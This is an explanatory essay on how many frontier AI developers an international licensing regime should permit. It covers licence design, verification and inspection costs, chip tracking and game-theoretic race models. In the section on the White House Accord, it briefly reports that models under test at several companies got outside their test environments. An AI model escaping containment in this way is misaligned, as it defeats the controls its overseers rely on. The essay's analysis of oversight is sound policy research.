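# How many frontier AI developers an international licensing regime should permit

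## What a frontier AI licence would permit, and what is being counted

Frontier AI development is the training of AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is an organisation that does it. Under an international licensing regime, states would agree to forbid such development without a licence and to apply common rules to licence-holders. No such regime exists as of December 2026. States creating one would have to settle how many developers may hold a licence at once, either by writing a number into the agreement or by setting conditions that only a limited number of organisations can meet. The number would affect how hard the agreement is to police, how fast licence-holders develop new systems, what happens when one of them fails, and who ends up with the power that the systems confer.

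### What a licence would cover

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into three stages. The developer first needs hardware, a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, which some companies own and many rent from a cloud provider. It then trains the system, which starts as a structure of random numbers and acquires its abilities by processing enormous amounts of data. Finally, the developer deploys the finished model, either by offering it to users through a website or other interface or by publishing it in full for anyone to download and alter.

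A licence could attach to any of these stages. Smith gives the example of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A state could instead grant a single licence at the start and require the developer to keep meeting its conditions until the model reaches customers. Or it could license only the release, and ask at that point how the developer had trained the model. Licensing only the release is weak on its own, because a thief could copy a half-trained model from a badly guarded data centre before any licence was required.

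Smith's conditions are mostly about security and testing. Developers would train models only in secure facilities, restrict which staff can access them, test them for dangerous capabilities at intervals during training and again before release, and monitor their behaviour afterwards. Smith admits that the science of such tests is at an early stage. An international regime could add a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every licensee at once, such as a limit on speed or training compute.

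A licence is a permission that somebody can refuse. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) contrasts two American proposals from June 2026, of which only Anthropic's meets this definition. OpenAI's proposal would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate frontier models before release, but the Center could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation overran its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, which draws on aircraft certification, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, but this power applies only at deployment. A regime meant to control the number of frontier developers needs the power to refuse permission before training, because an organisation that has trained a frontier system is a frontier developer even if it may not sell that system.

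### From a national licence to an international one

A national licence binds only the developers that one state can reach, so an American licence would not restrict a company in Hangzhou. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

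The parties to an international regime are states. Each promises to forbid unlicensed frontier development on its own territory and to hold its licensees to the common rules. An international body might issue the licences itself, or certify national authorities to issue them. Either way, the parties need verification, which means checking that the others are keeping the agreement and that nobody is carrying on undeclared development. They will also disagree over whose firms get the licences, a dispute that a national regulator mostly avoids. A regulator in Washington may not much mind which American firms hold the licences, but a government that signs a treaty allowing five will want to know how many its own firms will get.

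N is the number of licensees. A cap is a maximum for N set in the rules. With a cap of five, a sixth applicant is refused however good its safety record. A floor is a minimum that the regime commits to maintaining. If the floor is three and a bankruptcy leaves two licensees, the regime has to find another, perhaps by easing its terms or by paying. An agreement might have both a cap and a floor, or neither. With neither, nobody chooses N directly, and it is the number of applicants that meet the entry criteria, which are the conditions of safety, security, finance and conduct for getting a licence. Smith warned that sprawling and over-complex requirements could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies.

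### The White House Accord

At the end of 2026, the closest thing to a licensing regime is a voluntary American agreement. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

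The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models that break into computer systems unbidden;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up;
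- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all of the above.

The worry about break-ins had a basis in fact, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test got outside their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

The signatories set dates later, at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*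 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord does not amount to a licence. A company that never signed may train what it likes, and so may a signatory that breaks its word. The text sets no penalties and does not address how fast anyone develops, as Gan (2026) observes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation made formal, with a vague reference to laws that might follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". Six companies signed, but the Accord does not cap the number of developers. Gan notes that writing the four layers into law would make them binding and still leave speed to each developer. It would also leave N unset, since a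 statute that makes every frontier developer hire an auditor does not limit how many developers there are.

### Companies, projects, sites and governments

The Accord's list of signatories shows why counting companies can be difficult. Reports from September list six signatories, including xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Reports from December also list six, but with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI. A register of company names would record one departure and one arrival, though the AI project behind the two names may well be the same.

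A count of developers can mean a count of companies, independent projects, training sites or host governments. A project is independent here if the people who run it can decide for themselves what to train and when to stop. The four counts can easily differ, as some invented cases show.

| Invented case | Companies | Independent projects | Training sites | Host governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
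| Two companies under one owner who directs both, each with its own data centre | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Five rival companies in one country, each with its own data centre | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| One government project contracted to three firms on a single campus | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One company training across four data centres in two countries | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The two companies with one owner are competitors on paper, but the owner can tell both to speed up or have them quickly pool their models. A regime that issued them two licences in order to have two separate decision-makers would have got only one. The five rivals make separate decisions unless their government intervenes. It can order all five to stop, or commandeer the best of them, so a foreign treaty partner may reasonably see a single adversary with five laboratories. The contracted project pays three firms, but there is only one decision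 about what to train. Smith's example of Microsoft and OpenAI is somewhat similar, since one company runs the chips and the other trains the model.

The right count depends on the purpose. The work of verification depends a good deal on the number of sites, because inspectors visit buildings. Racing, which means developing faster or with less care than one would prefer because rivals may get ahead, depends on the number of independent projects. For the balance of power between states, the number of governments may matter most. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose starts with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, however many companies each has. A drafter who wanted N to be meaningful would probably license independent projects and treat companies under common control as one applicant.

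### The effective number

Even a careful count gives a giant and a straggler the same weight. The effective number corrects for this. Write each licensee's share of the total as a fraction, square the shares, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

The sum of squares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. If four licensees have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Four equal licensees would give exactly 4. If one had 85 percent and the other three had 5 percent each, the effective number would be about 1.4, which is close to a monopoly even though N is 4.

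The measure can also account for ownership. If the licensees with 30 and 20 percent have the same owner, they can be counted as one licensee with 50 percent. The squares are then 0.16, 0.25 and 0.01, and the effective number falls from 3.3 to about 2.4, although the regime has withdrawn no licence. Adding a very small licensee changes the effective number little. If a newcomer takes 2 percent and the original four shrink in proportion, N rises from 4 to 5, but the effective number rises only to about 3.5.

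The answer depends on whether the shares are of computing power, customers or something else, since a developer with a third of the computing power might have a tenth of the customers. For some dangers, even a developer with a small share counts in full. A thief who wants a frontier model needs only one badly guarded developer, even one with 5 percent of the market.

### How many there are now

Khan, writing in June 2026 about regulation in the United States, put the current number at "roughly five frontier labs". That matches the Accord's list, which still had six names in December, if one excludes Nvidia as chiefly a chip supplier. Gan's model of the race has three developers, but Gan took that number from another group's worked example and does not present it as a count of actual developers. How many Chinese developers to add depends on how far behind the frontier a developer can be and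 still count. If the six-month gap that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 still holds, a strict definition excludes them and a slightly looser one includes at least one.

### The answers in print

The lowest number of licensed frontier developers in published proposals is zero. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have drafted an agreement under which nobody would hold a frontier licence for now. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, in effect a licence for smaller work, and runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when they wrote the draft, took about four times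 the upper limit to train. They set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because better algorithms make a model of any given size more capable each year. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

Their case against licensing does not depend on N. They argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make a very advanced AI hold to human values, so a licensing authority would have no sound basis for setting entry criteria or granting even one frontier licence. This argument depends on their view of how hard the technical problem is. They acknowledge that they do not fully defend that view in the draft, but add that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be reason enough to halt. They also concede that the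 halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist. The halt would last until the problem is solved, potentially for decades, and states would then still have to decide on N.

Others would permit one developer, a joint international project. Scher and colleagues list such a project among the alternatives to their own plan, and the philosopher William MacAskill has worked out his own version. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a network of laboratories implies a few developers. Smith's licence has no cap and would go to any developer that met its conditions.

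## How the number of licensees changes the work of verification

States would need verification however many developers they licensed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which models several AI institutions on nuclear ones, lists as an advantage that governance can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Having so few licensees would make it easier to inspect them, but would help much less with finding undeclared development.

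### What inspectors would check at a licensee

Inspectors would first establish how many chips the licensee has, where they are and how they are connected. They would then examine the training runs. To tell whether a run broke a common rule, they need to know how much computing it used and what data and code went into it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that much of the problem is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors who have identified the models, data and code can run any test the agreement calls for.

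Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, and taps could intercept data passing between chips. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, which inspectors could compare with what the declared work should have used. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, but states would want several in case one failed. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but they fail if the conspirators are loyal and good at lying.

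Research is harder to inspect than computing because a new training method may not show up in power use. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that states keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Their small number would not help if they moved to a country that refuses to cooperate, or if AI systems did the research themselves.

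Inspectors would also have to examine security, because a stolen model is a frontier system that no licence covers. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that auditors examine security and company governance as well as the models, partly because tests of models are unreliable. Rewording a prompt can change the results considerably, and the British government's AI institute has warned that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Inspectors therefore have to examine the training as well as the finished model.

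### Which costs grow with the number

Some of this work is the same for one licensee as for twenty. Somebody has to design the taps and sensors, persuade rival governments that the devices contain no back doors, and build small computing clusters that both sides trust to analyse the readings. Baker and colleagues list most of these tasks as open problems. The first licensee therefore takes more work to verify than later ones, which can use the same designs.

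Other verification work grows with total compute. A data centre needs the same sensors and sealed server cases no matter who owns it. If the regime splits a million chips among six licensees instead of two, inspectors still have about the same amount of hardware to watch.

Some verification work grows with N because inspectors have to understand each developer separately. Every licensee has its own code, managers, security arrangements and staff to interview. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that developers use different chips and wire them together in different ways, so monitoring technology has to adapt to each cluster. The number of training runs probably rises as well. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a company able to do frontier runs would do only one or two a year, each taking months. At that rate,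 inspectors would have two to four runs a year to follow with two licensees, and six to twelve with six.

### A simple model of a shared inspectorate

A small calculation shows how much this might matter. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose there are N licensees and each has a yearly chance v of breaking a rule. An inspectorate has a total effort B, which it divides equally, and k measures how effective a unit of effort is. If every unit of effort has the same independent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that all of it misses is exp(−kB/N). The expected number of undetected breaches in a year is then

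N · v · exp(−kB/N)

Let v be 0.1 and kB be 6. In the fourth column of the table, total effort stays at 6 for any number of licensees. In the last column, the budget grows with N, as it would if each licensee paid a fee, so each licensee always gets 3 units.

| Licensees | Effort on each, shared budget | Chance of missing a breach, shared budget | Undetected breaches a year, shared budget | Undetected breaches a year, growing budget |
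|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If licensees share a fixed inspection budget, going from two licensees to six raises the expected number of undetected breaches from 0.01 to 0.22 a year, or from one a century to one every four or five years. A factor of three comes from having three times as many licensees that might cheat, and a factor of about seven comes from spreading the same inspectors more thinly. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of licensees, only the factor of three remains. Holding the figure at 0.01 with six licensees would take about four times the original budget, rather than three, because inspectors would have to inspect each licensee more closely than they did when there were two.

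A breach by one of two licensees is arguably worse than a breach by one of six, since each of the two has half of the computing power. Weighting each breach by the licensee's share of computing power removes the factor of three but leaves the factor of seven. On these numbers, verification is still easier with fewer licensees, but the advantage is mostly financial.

The calculation also treats v as fixed, but a developer's willingness to cheat depends on its chance of being caught. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models that choice for two countries that have agreed to pause. A country that secretly advances is caught in time with probability 1 − exp(−m·w), where m is the intensity of monitoring and w is the response window, the time the other side has to react. In Gan's example, the window is 12 months because the lagging country would need that long to catch up with the paused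 leader. A detection chance of about 32 percent is then enough to make cheating unprofitable, though a country that cheats anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

In the illustration, the shared budget keeps each licensee's yearly chance of detection above that 32 percent threshold for any N up to fifteen. But Gan finds that a rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The same budget would then deter at most five licensees. Gan models countries, not companies, and the payoffs are invented, so neither fifteen nor five is a recommendation. Still, the comparison suggests that a few closely matched developers can be harder to police than a larger group in which most trail far behind.

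The cost of monitoring can also determine whether there is an agreement, because neither country in Gan's model will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In the example, cooperation can last until month 18.9 of the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation cannot begin. The regime could therefore lose its members if the number of licensees made inspection much more expensive.

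### The scale of nuclear inspection

The nearest existing inspectorate on this scale is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. NEI Magazine reported that in 2023, when the workload was about the same, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, or roughly eleven days per site. To supplement these visits, the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

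In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, 39 percent of its operational regular budget. That is about €130,000 for each of 1,300 nuclear sites. If five AI licensees had ten data centres apiece, and each data centre cost ten times the nuclear average to inspect, inspections would cost about €65 million a year. Rich states could easily pay for six licensees or ten at that rate. Qualified staff may be scarcer than money, since every licensee would want to hire an inspector who can follow a frontier training run.

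States might not pay, however. The IAEA says that it already safeguards a record amount of material and expects more, yet its member states gave it no budget increase for 2026, even for inflation. They approved 3.8 percent a year less than a draft budget that kept pace with prices. An AI inspectorate funded by government contributions might well face the conditions in the shared-budget column of the table. A fee on each licensee, or on each chip, would avoid this.

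The IAEA divides its effort unequally, whereas the illustration assumes an equal split. For each state, the agency's analysts identify the technical routes to a weapon and estimate how long each would take, as the agency explains in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors check short routes and those that involve the most sensitive material most often and most intensively. An AI inspectorate could likewise assign most of its people to the licensees closest to a dangerous capability. A small licensee would then add less to the work of verification than a simple count implies, although its security would need as much attention as any other licensee's.

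The IAEA's figures are a poor guide to the cost of a data centre visit because data centres differ from nuclear plants. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether a state has removed any, but a trained model is a file that can be copied without changing the original. Barnett puts the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and doubts that a state could ever prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Data centres also have much more to seal. If eight chips share a server, a single cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 server cases, about half the total number of seals the IAEA checked in 2025.

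Nuclear and AI verification also differ in timescale. The IAEA treats a route to a weapon as near-term if it takes two years or less. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The IAEA does work faster where the danger is greatest, and aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2026).

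After military attacks on its nuclear facilities in 2025, Iran told the UN's nuclear watchdog that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Inspectors got into each of the undamaged facilities at least once, but the agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is. The same could happen in an AI regime if one party shut inspectors out. If there were two licensees of equal size in different countries, a single refusal would leave half of the world's licensed frontier development unmonitored.

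### Development outside the licences

The inspections described so far take place at declared sites. Baker and colleagues treat detecting undeclared computing as a separate task with two parts. Inspectors must account for all the work done in known data centres, and they must check that no hidden ones exist, including large collections of chips scattered over many small sites.

Nuclear experience suggests that ruling out undeclared activity is much harder than checking what has been declared. By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any other. States do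 sometimes have undeclared material. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board recalled long-standing questions about undeclared locations in Iran, at some of which inspectors had detected nuclear material.

Reducing the number of licensees does not shorten the search for hidden chips. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have no frontier licensees to visit, but they would still need intelligence agencies to look for such chips, compulsory reporting by chip owners, checks on electricity use, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's demand. A regime with one or ten licensees would need the same measures.

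Having fewer licensees may even make the search harder, because it leaves more organisations that can build frontier systems without a licence. To add them to the earlier illustration, suppose that ten organisations could do frontier development, that each one without a licence has a 5 percent chance a year of trying in secret, and that half of the secret projects escape notice. With two licensees, the eight unlicensed organisations add 0.2 undetected projects a year, compared with 0.1 from the four that remain if six are licensed. Adding these figures to the undetected breaches by licensees gives the totals below.

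| Inspection budget | Two licensees | Six licensees |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Growing with N | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Six licensees is still worse if the inspectorate's budget is fixed, but better if the budget grows. This result depends heavily on the invented figure of 5 percent. A company refused a licence in a state that enforces the treaty may turn to other work, and its engineers may join a licensee. A government that thinks licences were allocated unfairly is a more serious worry, since it can hide a project on a military base and need not fear its own police. Barnett notes that states may keep chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let foreigners count them. A government that did this would struggle to prove it had no hidden project, even if it had none.

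Some governments may never join. Finke considers an agreement among China and the members of NATO in which a non-member, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build. Finke would let members withdraw at four months' notice, the time that the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This would protect members from falling behind, but it would end the restraint. Licensing the newcomer would be an alternative, but a strict cap on the number of licences would rule it out.

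Hiding a project would not be very easy at present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. According to a 2023 estimate, only around 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so investigators studying electricity grids would have a short list to start from. They could still miss some. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state with naval reactors might power a large site off the grid. Investigators who spot an underground construction site may also be unable to tell whether it is a data centre.

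A hidden project also needs fewer chips over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. Even if they were today's H100s, those chips would draw less than 5 megawatts, too little to appear on the list of large data centres. If the licensees are advancing quickly, such a project would be three years out of date, but if a common rule has slowed them down, it may be close to the frontier. A stricter common rule therefore makes the search for undeclared development more important, however many licensees there are.

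### Counting chips and locking them

The most practical way to find undeclared development may be to track advanced AI chips. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique number and entering it in an international registry. Owners would report every sale, creating a chain of custody from the factory onwards, and auditors would visit a random sample to check that the chips were still there. States without an approved system of AI regulation could not import the chips.

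Very few firms make AI chips, which is the main reason to think tracking them could work. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of nuclear equipment under export control, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia, which designs the chips; TSMC of Taiwan, which fabricates them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Inspectors watching a few factories could record nearly all new chips, whether two developers or twenty bought them.

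Chips already sold are harder to track. Barnett expects that some will have been smuggled without records, and that a state which sees a treaty coming may stockpile chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but a registry that covers 95 percent of chips could fail if the missing 5 percent are enough for a frontier training run. Developers may also learn to train a model across many small clusters, each below the size that the treaty monitors.

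Regulators could enforce some of the rules through hardware. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips whose location can be verified, and encrypted connections that would let a regulator limit how many chips can work together. They also describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs no operations without a valid cryptographic licence. This chip licence is separate from a developer's permission to do frontier work, but a regime could link the two by issuing large quantities of chip licences only to approved developers. Stolen or smuggled chips would then not run.

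These designs need more work. Chips now in use would need to be replaced or added to, new designs take a long time to reach production, and a government that physically holds a chip can take it apart. O'Gara and colleagues say robust protection against tampering by states is essential and needs further research. Offline licensing would also let whoever issues the chip licences switch off a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such step.

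Chip controls make the difficulty of verification depend less on N and more on the number of chips and factories. They also make a small group of licensees more viable. If they reduced the share of secret projects that escape notice from one half to one tenth, the totals in the illustration would be 0.05 for both two and six licensees with a growing budget, and 0.05 for two and 0.24 for six with a shared budget. A regime therefore has more reason to license additional developers, rather than exclude them, if it cannot track chips well.

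### Rivals as a source of information

Having several licensees may also make some parts of inspection easier. Inspectors need to know what a normal training run looks like. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate, from a description of the work and the cluster, how efficiently the chips could run and how much power they would draw. If there are several licensees, an inspector can compare them instead of relying on a single licensee's account of what is normal. If one reports the same chips and the same kind of model as the others but uses a third more electricity, the inspector can ask why.

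The IAEA similarly sought outside help to define a model facility with standard processing times, which it used to judge how quickly a state could build a secret nuclear plant. It asked specialists from the European Commission and thirteen governments, including those of Russia and the United States, so no single government's experts decided what was plausible. An AI inspectorate with one licensee would have to find its independent experts among people who had never trained a frontier model or who had left the licensee.

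Rivals also have a motive to watch each other. A developer that keeps to a speed limit loses customers to one that cheats, and its engineers are well placed to notice when a competitor's new model is better than the declared computing could have made it. Developers also learn about each other's work by hiring each other's staff. The same motive can produce false reports, since even a baseless accusation is useful if it subjects a competitor to a month of inspections. Gan's model leaves this problem out by assuming that every finding is true. A real inspectorate would have to investigate a rival's complaint before accepting it, and perhaps penalize accusations made in bad faith.

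Inspectors need only a few licensees to benefit from comparing their figures. If two licensees submit inconsistent figures, inspectors cannot tell from the figures alone which is wrong, or whether the two just work differently. A third licensee usually makes it clearer which of them is unusual. A fourth and a fifth help somewhat, mainly by guarding against collusion between two licensees, but each also brings another set of staff to interview and another building to secure. For inspecting declared work, this is a stronger reason to avoid a single licensee than to prefer six over three.

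## Whether more developers race harder: three models that disagree

Licensees that pass every inspection may still race where the rules let them choose how fast or how carefully to work, and the number of rivals may affect how hard they race. Most of the evidence is theoretical because there is only one frontier AI industry, and researchers can't observe it under the same conditions with a different number of developers. Three game-theoretic models address the question directly, and they disagree. In one, adding developers nearly always increases the danger. In another, two developers are usually the most dangerous number, and each additional one reduces the danger slightly. In the third, danger rises steeply from two developers to three and levels off at four.

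All three models use a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In each, a developer considering taking slightly less care weighs how much this would raise its chance of winning against how much of the extra danger it would count as its own loss. The number of developers, N, affects both sides of this comparison, but how it does so differs between the models.

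### One winner, who alone can cause the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models N teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level alone.

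A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters. If µ is 6, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to only a sixth of the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

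Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/N. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The gain is therefore εse/µ. On the other side, the team's AI has become more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the cost is ε/N. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

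se/µ = 1/N, which gives s = µ/(eN)

The probability of disaster is then

1 − µ/(eN)

as long as µ is smaller than eN. If µ is larger, skill matters so much that every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. With e and µ both at 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run 80 percent. The gain from skimping, ε/µ, is the same for any number of teams, while the cost shrinks as each team becomes less likely to be the one whose AI matters.

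Now suppose that every team knows every capability. The strongest team leads the runner-up by some gap ∆. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety level ∆ below the leader's, so its payoff from winning would be s − ∆. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = ∆/e, so that is the safest the leader can afford to be, unless the gap is so wide that it can be completely safe. Extra teams narrow the gap at the top, which averages µ/(N + 1). When µ is no larger than e, the risk is

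1 − µ/(e(N + 1))

With e and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent.

The remaining case is the one in which each team knows only its own capability. Write k for e(N − 1) + 1. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/k, or complete safety if x is above k. The risk is

1 − µN/((N + 1)k) if µ is below k, and (k/µ)^N/(N + 1) if µ is k or more.

Here more teams can help. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls from about 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks, and the winner is weak enough to do so one time in sixteen with two teams and only one time in thirty-two with five. When a winner among five does take risks, it also skimps less on safety. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. But with ten teams and µ = 6, the risk rises to 3.8 percent, because each team becomes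 less careful as the number of rivals grows, and eventually this outweighs the benefit of a stronger winner.

A licensing regime would probably not produce the private case, because inspectors would test every licensee's models, governments would compare the results, and competitors would learn much of this. In the public case, where all teams know each other's capability, the risk at e = 0.5 and µ = 6 rises from 8 percent with two teams to 19 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams add danger in the public case, and also when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, unless the teams are already completely safe.

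### Many products, and the least careful one sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competition between developers whose technology could cause a catastrophe for all of them, and applies the model to AI. Each of N developers chooses x, how freely its AI may act. A higher x makes a stronger product, but if any developer's x reaches an unknown threshold, the technology turns catastrophic and every developer gets a payoff of −1.

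If there is no catastrophe, the products compete. A developer's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α across all developers, where α measures how decisive a small advantage is. The winner gets π and the others get 0. One can also read the chances as market shares, in which case several products remain on sale.

In this model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer, so the others gain nothing by being more careful. They can match its recklessness and become more competitive without making a catastrophe more likely. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of recklessness, x, and the developer that values winning most determines which levels can be sustained.

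Polborn's surprising result concerns how much a developer gains by raising its x above the common level. If all developers are equal and one raises its x by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The factor (N − 1)/N² is 1/4 for two developers, 2/9 for three, 3/16 for four and 4/25 for five. A slight edge helps most in an even contest between two, because in a larger field the developer can still lose to many others.

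The cost of going beyond the common level hardly shrinks as N grows. A catastrophe takes away the developer's survival, worth 1, and the prize it could expect, worth π/N. Only the second part gets smaller with more rivals. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". Developers can therefore hold at a level of x only if

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ the survival elasticity

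where the survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1 percent. If the risk is proportional to x, the best equilibrium has a simple solution. Write A for the left-hand side, which simplifies to (N − 1)απ/(N² + Nπ). The probability of catastrophe is A/(1 + A). With α = 3 and π = 0.1, that comes to 6.7 percent for two developers, 6.1 for three and 4.5 for five. With a much more decisive contest, α = 30, it is 42 percent for two and 32 percent for five. A single developer, with nobody to beat, would stay at the safe level.

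The claim that two rivals are worst holds only if the prize is not too large. A is απ/(4 + 2π) for two developers and 2απ/(9 + 3π) for three, so it is larger for two only when π is below 1. When π is between 1 and 5, three developers are the most dangerous number. At π = 3 and α = 3, for example, the risk is 47 percent with two developers, 50 percent with three and 47 percent with five.

A developer with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for victory or catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a bet. Perhaps most people would, but the bet is more attractive to someone who regards a rival's victory as a disaster in itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that the heads of AI companies believe the winner of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human mental work, will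 decide humanity's fate. In Armstrong's terms, π equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, so π reaches 1 when e is one half. Enmity between two licensees from hostile countries could well be higher.

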